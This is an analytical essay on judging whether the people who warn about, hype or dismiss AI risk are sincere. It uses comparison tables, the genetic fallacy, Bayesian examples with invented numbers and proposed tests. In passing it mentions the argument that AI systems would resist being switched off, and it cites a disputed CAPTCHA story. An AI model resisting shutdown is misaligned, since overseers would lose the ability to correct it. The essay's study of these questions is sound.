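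A list of tactics can still help readers. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism*, mapped the persuasion techniques in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages. They found that learning these techniques could help people and language models judge claims they knew little about, without making them more cynical about true ones. Simply encouraging doubt can reduce belief in accurate information. Fear, conspiracy and fabrication are at the core of the playbook, but a reader who learned only to distrust fear would reject many correct warnings.

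### The same claim from different speakers

Each column of the table groups people with very different interests. The next table separates them and shows whether there is evidence that they chose a claim, or its wording or timing, for its effect on others.

| Speaker | Capability hype | Risk alarm | Risk dismissal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Documented: Google's Gemini video | Partly: Altman planned the timing of a 2015 letter | Partly: Zuckerberg reportedly asked Musk to tone down his warnings |
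| Chip makers and investors | Not found | Not found | Partly: Andreessen and Horowitz fund a campaign for lighter rules |
| Academics | Not found | Not found | Partly: undisclosed company ties |
| Campaign groups | Not found | Documented: messages tested for how much concern they raise | Documented: paid influencers |

Campaigners who warn about AI have the clearest record of making strategic claims, yet hardly anyone doubts that they are worried. They test messages because they want people to act. Evidence that a claim is strategic is therefore not evidence that it is insincere.

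The "not found" entries for chip makers also deserve some suspicion while Nvidia's files are not public. The entry for academics who warn is easier to trust. Swoboda and colleagues point out that many signatories of the 2023 extinction statement, including academics, politicians and philanthropists, did not share the technology executives' possible self-interest.

One company can also belong in several cells. OpenAI warns of catastrophe, its president funds the campaign for lighter rules, and its lawyers sent subpoenas to nonprofits that want stricter ones. A single score for "the industry" or "the doomers" would hide these differences.

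### Why alarm needs a different checklist

Goldberg and Vandenberg define the tactics in terms of the scientific evidence that threatens an industry and the story that suits it. If a company benefits from fear of its own product, evidence of danger suits it, so it has nothing to attack or deny. Risk alarm scored "not found" on attacking study design, invoking overregulation and questioning causation, but a company that was exaggerating the danger would have no use for any of these tactics. Citizens for Fire Safety, for example, deceived lawmakers but had no reason to question whether fires kill people.

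A low score on this checklist therefore can't clear the people who warn about AI. A fairer comparison is with industries and governments that exaggerated danger, as in the cases of flame retardants, disease mongering, the missile gap and the Iraq war. Kaufmann (2004) writes in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* that President George W. Bush and his senior officials were determined from early 2001 to change Iraq's regime, and later justified the war with claims that were greatly exaggerated and in some respects baseless.

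| Feature | Historical example | Risk alarm about AI |
|---|---|---|
| The speaker sells protection from the danger | Flame retardants, drugs, missiles | Partly: Anthropic offers AI that finds security flaws |
| The speaker stresses the highest estimate | 39% of men with erection problems | Partly: worst cases get the most attention, but lower estimates are public |
| The evidence is invented or distorted | The baby in the burn surgeon's story | Partly: the CAPTCHA story |
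| A front group hides the sellers | Citizens for Fire Safety | Partly: Public First Action's unnamed donors |
| The goal came before the evidence | The Iraq war | Not found: the executives' fears came before their companies |
| Later facts contradicted the warning | The missile gap | Partly: GPT-2, but nobody can yet check extinction |

Risk alarm resembles these cases in several small ways but lacks the most important feature, a remedy for sale. The flame retardant makers sold protection against the danger they described. Anthropic's security tools protect against hackers, which might explain some exaggeration about hacking, but Anthropic sells nothing that prevents extinction.

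Even a high score would not have shown that the speakers were lying. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* notes that threat inflation "need not involve lying". American leaders often inflate threats by dwelling on worst-case scenarios, which an honest person might also do out of fear.

### What an interest proves

Even if Anthropic makes money when people fear AI, it does not follow that AI is or isn't dangerous. Rejecting a claim because of an irrelevant fact about its origin is the genetic fallacy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies find that their pollution is within the law. The result suits the owners, but the studies may still be sound.

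People can also make the same mistake in a speaker's favor, by believing a claim because the speaker lost or risked money to make it. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician whose position on gun control loses her campaign donations. We might admire her courage, but it doesn't make her right. Likewise, the fact that Daniel Kokotajlo risked his shares is little evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

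Klement also explains why it is hard to show that a belief is false by pointing to its disreputable origin. A Magic 8 Ball is a terrible way to answer yes-or-no questions, yet it is right about half the time. To infer that a belief is probably false, one would need to show that it came from a process that produces mostly false beliefs, and such processes are rare. Greed and wishful thinking are unreliable, but they don't consistently produce false beliefs.

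Motive matters when a claim rests on somebody's word. Fallacy Files' *Genetic Fallacy* distinguishes an argument, which we can assess without knowing who made it, from testimony, whose origin affects how much weight it deserves. People who defer to the labs usually rely on testimony. They reason that the labs know the technology best and are most likely afraid because there is something to fear. Klement thinks this kind of reasoning can be legitimate, and that it is also legitimate to offer a rival explanation, such as money. A rival explanation weakens the argument but doesn't show that the fear is mistaken.

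In an example with invented numbers, a reader puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and then hears a lab's chief executive warn of one. If such executives would give the warning 90% of the time when the danger was real and 60% of the time when it wasn't, the reader should move from 5% to about 7%. If they would give it 90% of the time either way because it was good for business, the reader should stay at 5%. The business interest makes the warning uninformative in the second case, but it doesn't give the reader a reason to go below 5%.

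How much the speaker matters also depends on what else the listener knows. According to the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, someone who fully knows the arguments learns very little more from the authority of the person making them. Anyone can read the argument that very different AI systems would all resist being switched off, so the motives of people who repeat it hardly matter. A lab's motives matter much more when it describes what an unreleased model did in a private test.

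Interests are also only one of the five kinds of evidence that Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests a layperson can use to choose between experts. The others are the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their expertise (including formal credentials) and their track records. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance*, considers the case in which every available expert may be biased, and suspects that this is our usual situation. The debate about AI comes close to that case. If everyone has something to gain, a rule of distrusting interested parties leaves nobody to listen to, and a layperson has to rely mostly on the arguments and track records.

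### Combining evidence about sincerity

Evidence about a speaker's sincerity is mixed, and Bayes' rule gives a way to combine it. The likelihood ratio for each observation is its probability if the speaker is sincere divided by its probability if the speaker is not. Multiplying the previous odds of sincerity by this ratio gives the new odds. The table applies the rule to an imaginary chief executive who warns about AI, again with invented numbers, starting from even odds.

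| Observation | Probability if sincere | Probability if insincere | Likelihood ratio | New odds of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The executive warned about AI years before having a company | 60% | 15% | 4 | 4 to 1 |
| Hundreds of employees sign a similar warning | 60% | 20% | 3 | 12 to 1 |
| The company opposes a strict safety bill | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 6 to 1 |

Odds of 6 to 1 are a probability of 86%. But multiplying the ratios assumes that, once we know whether the executive is sincere, none of the observations makes the others more or less likely. That probably isn't true of the first two. An executive who spent years warning about AI will have attracted worried employees, and they will sign letters even if the executive never believed the warnings or no longer does.

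Suppose that, after such a history, an insincere executive's employees would sign 50% of the time instead of 20%. The letter's likelihood ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and the final odds fall to 2.4 to 1, or 71%. For a more suspicious observer who began with odds of 1 to 4, the same correction lowers the probability that the executive is sincere from 60% to 38%, so this observer now concludes that the executive is probably insincere.

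Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes, so counting them adds nothing to the guru's credibility. Coady objects in *When experts disagree* that the principle behind this case is not true in general. The objection is relevant to AI labs because their employees are not slavish followers. Some would presumably refuse to sign the letter if they saw nothing worrying at work, so it should still count as some evidence, and its ratio in the example therefore stays above 1.

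### Tests that would tell sincerity from strategy

Better evidence would help more than better arithmetic. The table ranks seven tests, starting with those whose results would be hardest to explain away.

| Rank | Test | Result if the speaker is sincere | Result if the speaker is insincere | Who could run it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compare leaders' private estimates of the danger with their public ones | They match | Those who warn sound calmer in private, and those who dismiss the danger sound more worried | Courts or the FTC |
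| 2 | Ask companies that warn to back a strict bill while it can still pass | They support it, or name a strict version they would support | They support only weak versions | Legislators |
| 3 | Offer companies that dismiss the danger narrow, insured liability for disasters | They accept | They refuse every version | Legislators and insurers |
| 4 | Give outside evaluators full access and the right to publish | The company agrees, and its private results match its claims | The company refuses, or its own results contradict its claims | AISI or METR |
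| 5 | Score every dated forecast a company makes | Errors go both ways | Errors nearly always flatter the company | Epoch AI |
| 6 | Compare sponsored and independent papers on AI risk | Similar conclusions | Conclusions suit the sponsor | Academics |
| 7 | Show investors the same company with and without a warning of catastrophe | No prediction | The warning raises the price they would pay, if it is advertising that works | Economists |

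Private documents come first because they settled the argument about tobacco. Goldberg and Vandenberg call legal discovery, which forces companies to hand over their files, essential to all five of their case studies. A fair test would require internal documents from Meta, Nvidia and Andreessen Horowitz as well as from OpenAI and Anthropic. Obtaining these would be harder than reading them. *INDRA* (2026) describes an AI tool that can run up to one hundred agents in parallel to explore the archives of the tobacco, fossil fuel and chemical industries.

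The second and third tests should let the company propose a version it could accept, so that it can't blame a refusal on the drafting. A company would have a serious inconsistency to explain if it warned of extinction but could not name any strict law it would support, or if it called the danger imaginary but would not insure against any part of it.

The last three tests are weaker because honest people could also fail them. Enthusiasts make forecasts that are too high, and sponsors often find researchers who already agree with them. The investor experiment tests only whether warnings are profitable, so a positive result would establish a motive but not whether anyone acted on it. But it is the cheapest test in the table, and economists could run it without a subpoena or any company's permission.
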